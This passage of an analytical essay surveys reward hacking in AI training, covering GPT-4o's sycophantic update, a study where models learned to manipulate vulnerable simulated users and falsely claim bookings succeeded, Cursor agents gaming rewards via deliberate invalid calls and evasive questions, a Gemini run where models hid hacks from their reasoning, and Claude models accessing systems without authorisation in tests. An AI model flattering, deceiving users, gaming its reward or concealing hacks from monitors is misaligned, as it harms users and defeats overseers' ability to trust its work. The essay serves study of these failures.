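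Training in a learned simulator doesn't restrict an agent's planning either. Credit passes back through the whole imagined rollout, so the agent can learn any multi-step hack that the simulator reproduces, such as blocking the camera in Camera Dropbox. A better world model removes exploits that depend on errors in the simulated physics, but not those that depend on a badly chosen reward.

The closest thing to an overseer in these experiments is the model that judges the generated video. A policy could learn movements that only look successful on video, much as the diamond thief fools the camera by putting a picture in front of it. Sharma and colleagues list errors by the judging model and reward hacking among their concerns, and they warn that policies may exploit false physics in the generated video. But the judging model only has to recognise an eggplant in a sink, and the robot can't talk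 to it. Studying deception would require an agent that can describe its own work to a judge that can't easily check it.

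## What deployed systems show

Unlike those robots, a chatbot whose reward includes users' ratings constantly talks to the people who judge it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, whose training had included such ratings, and withdrew it within days. Cases like this come from products with real customers, but companies usually change several things at once and choose what to publish.

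### Thumbs-up in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Someone who asks whether to quit a job will usually rate the answer after reading it but before seeing how the decision turns out. Such a rating reflects the consequences only as far as the user foresees them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of how these ratings became a reward. Training already combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which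 had been limiting this sycophancy.

OpenAI did not give the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs average 0.4 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If the thumbs get a weight of $w$ and the main signal gets the rest, the flattering answer earns more when

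$$0.4w > 0.2(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ exceeds one third. At 30% the candid answer still wins by 0.02, and at 40% it loses by 0.04. Several small changes could cross that line together even if none of them does so alone.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with the rest, users seemed to like the new model. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update based on the positive results.

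The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would bring the reward closer to actual consequences, but a user who has come to depend on flattery may still be satisfied months later. OpenAI also promised to block launches because of qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good, so an expert's forecast could overrule users' measured reactions. The experts' unease was the better guide in this case, but one case can't show how often such unease would be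 a false alarm.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the withdrawal, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to train the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and they repeated the cycle.

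| Situation | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
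| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the third situation, the user rates the conversation after acting on the advice, so the rating reflects an actual consequence. But the rating comes too early to reflect the illness, because the first cigarette is pleasant and the illness comes decades later. Williams and colleagues admit that this part of their set-up is unrealistic.

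The harm didn't require long-term planning. Conversations in the therapy and politics tasks had only one reply, so preventing later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions, as MONA does, would have changed nothing there. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour significantly.

In another version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Even if it had harmed all of these users, only one in fifty randomly chosen conversations would have shown a problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. An average over all users, such as an A/B test result, can miss this kind of harm just as easily.

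Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the therapy task, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. In the booking task, using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking at all. The second model didn't flag this as harmful, and the ratings still rewarded it.

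Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same tendency. But no real people gave ratings, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The study shows that training on flawed user ratings can produce targeted manipulation. It doesn't show how common such flaws are among real users, or that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

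Coding agents often get their reward from a recorded result, because a computer can run tests and count how many pass. In the Gemini experiment, the agent could choose the tests for its own programs, and it wrote trivial ones. Agents can also exploit tests that someone else wrote.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding model Composer 2.5 on exercises that included rebuilding a feature engineers had removed from a working program. The program's existing tests supplied the reward. According to the website Random Chaos, which summarises Cursor's account, the model sometimes recovered deleted details from leftovers by reverse-engineering the stored files of a Python type checker and decompiling Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program. This might help a customer who had lost some code, but it is a hack here because the exercise was meant to teach the model to write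 the feature, and the tests check only whether the feature works.

Individual mistakes are also hard to identify from the final result. In a May 2026 post on the same model, Cursor explains that calling a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward when the agent makes hundreds of other calls. Its engineers therefore insert a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and train the model to act as it would with the hint. They also used the method for coding style and communication. This is process supervision, since someone has judged a particular step, and it supplements the recorded result.

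In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included evaluations for reward hacking. A more serious problem appeared in 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access, and the testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, including their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Rewarding an agent only for completing its task could encourage this willingness, but incidents during testing can't show which part of training was responsible.

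Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This penalised the model for talking about its hacks. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

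The penalty was based on a judgement about what the model had written rather than on a recorded result of its work. A model could avoid it by abandoning the hack or by leaving the hack out of its reasoning, much as the agent in the ransomware example could compress its code to get past the scanner. Google could tell which had happened only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer.

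In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore likely caused the difference between the runs, although two runs can differ for other reasons. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

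Cheating may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's experience is a reason to ask how cheating was detected in such a report, because a model that hides its hacks better will also seem to cheat less.

### Code that programmers accept

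Coding assistants that complete code as a person types get a reaction within seconds, when the programmer either accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The software can log this choice exactly, but it is a quick judgement about code the programmer has barely read and hasn't run.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, wanted to base these decisions on the time a suggestion saves, a better measure than acceptance. They couldn't estimate it because their best model of how long a programmer takes to check a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation. They predicted acceptance instead, using records of 535 programmers at Microsoft who had seen about 169,000 GitHub Copilot suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth of them.

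Mozannar and colleagues found that hiding code suggestions with a low predicted chance of acceptance would have removed 25% of those shown, and that programmers had rejected about 95% of the hidden ones. Because they replayed old records, they could not measure whether hiding the suggestions would have made programmers faster. They also note that a rejected suggestion can still be useful.

They also tested what happens when predicted acceptance determines which suggestion to show. Suppose each line of a seven-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, and the programmer accepts only faultless code. The programmer would accept the first line alone 90% of the time and the complete suggestion 48% of the time. A system that maximises the acceptance rate will therefore offer one line, even though the complete suggestion yields an average of 3.3 accepted lines, compared with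 0.9 for the single line.

The researchers found signs of this bias in 164 short Python problems. They cut off the correct solution at every possible point and used their model to predict which version a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the programmer had already written at least one line of the solution, the version rated most likely to be accepted ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems, and was a single token in at least 40. The bias did not appear when the programmer had written only a description. It may arise partly because the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which tend to be short.

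Cursor trained its assistant, Tab, on actual acceptances instead of filtering its suggestions by predicted ones. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

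so the model should speak up only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes the length of a suggestion into account, which should reduce the bias toward single lines. Each round of releasing a model and collecting reactions takes one and a half to two hours, because this kind of training needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, not an earlier one's.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. This helps anyone who finds such suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

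### Training on live reactions

For Composer, which carries out larger tasks, the company uses a wider range of user reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours, each trained on user responses to the previous one. Engineers test each version for serious declines before releasing it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a quick acceptance, because the programmer has had time to find fault with it.

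Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. The first arose because the engineers initially discarded examples containing an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the agent succeeds at some type of task 30% of the time, honest attempts score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Training therefore discourages honest attempts, while an invalid call carries no penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

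Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, so this was harder to recognise as a fault. Through monitoring, the engineers noticed that Composer was making edits less and less often, and they changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, since real users want their work done and every attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw. The clarifying questions only partly support this. No single question looks wrong to the user who receives it, and the pattern became visible only in a chart of the overall editing rate. Their argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but a hack is a reason to doubt that assumption.

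Users now typically react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time, so feedback will be less frequent but will concern finished work. The reward would then reflect the result more accurately, but it would be harder to tell which of the agent's actions deserved it.

### Podcasts that people still play after two months

OpenAI has promised to give weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes time to measure. Spotify has studied this delay in its podcast recommendations, where it wants to suggest shows that people will return to over two months. McDonald, Maystre and Lalmas (2023) explain in *Impatient Bandits* that waiting for that result slows learning, while early signs reflect the long-term goal only imperfectly. They therefore train on a forecast of the long-term result, which improves as results come in.

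The learner is a *bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about those it chooses. It doesn't have to pass credit back through a series of actions, so the main difficulty is the wait. The method works like this:

1. For each show, the system starts with an estimate of long-term engagement and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. It recommends the show to some listeners and records what they do.
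3. A *Bayesian filter* combines these partial results with any complete ones and updates the estimate and its uncertainty.
4. The system recommends promising shows more often, but still tries some whose value is uncertain.

In an invented example, a system initially forecasts that people will play a new show on 10 days out of 60, with a standard error of 4. After a week, listeners' behaviour gives a second estimate of 16 days, also with a standard error of 4. The two estimates are equally reliable, so the new forecast is their average, 13 days, with a standard error of 2.8. The system can use this forecast for the seven weeks before the two-month result is available. That result shows that the same listeners played the show on 12 days on average, with a standard error of 1. It already includes the first week, so it replaces the first-week estimate, and combining it with the original forecast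 gives 11.9 days.

McDonald and colleagues found that predicting the final result from early signals worked substantially better than optimising short-term signals or waiting for the complete result. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, 2025), a sequel with the same short title, reports that the method showed a significant advantage over both alternatives in an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users. It also proves a limit on how much reward the method loses while it learns, which depends on how much the early signals reveal about the final result.

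This is among the clearest practical successes for a forecast reward, and later results keep correcting the forecast. A podcast with a gripping first episode and dull later ones may score too high for a few weeks, until its listeners' behaviour brings the estimate down. A thumbs-up for bad advice gets no such correction unless someone records what happened to the user. The correction also has to arrive while early signals still predict the same later behaviour. If producers learn to make gripping first episodes, old data will overstate how many listeners stay.

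### What the companies can and can't measure

Spotify's A/B test is unusual in comparing different learning signals. Cursor's tests compare a new version of a product with an old one, so they can show that the new version does better but not how much the reward contributed. OpenAI has not published a version of GPT-4o trained with the other changes but without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so its explanation is an informed judgement.

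Published cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI explained a failure its users had already seen, while Cursor's posts help promote its products. A hack nobody noticed can't appear in a report, and a company may prefer not to describe one it fixed quietly. We therefore can't determine whether forecasts or recorded results go wrong more often by counting published cases.

Even a complete record would contain only measurements of the consequences. An edit can stay in a program for months because nobody has found its bug, and someone can play a podcast every day for two months and still wish they had spent the time differently.
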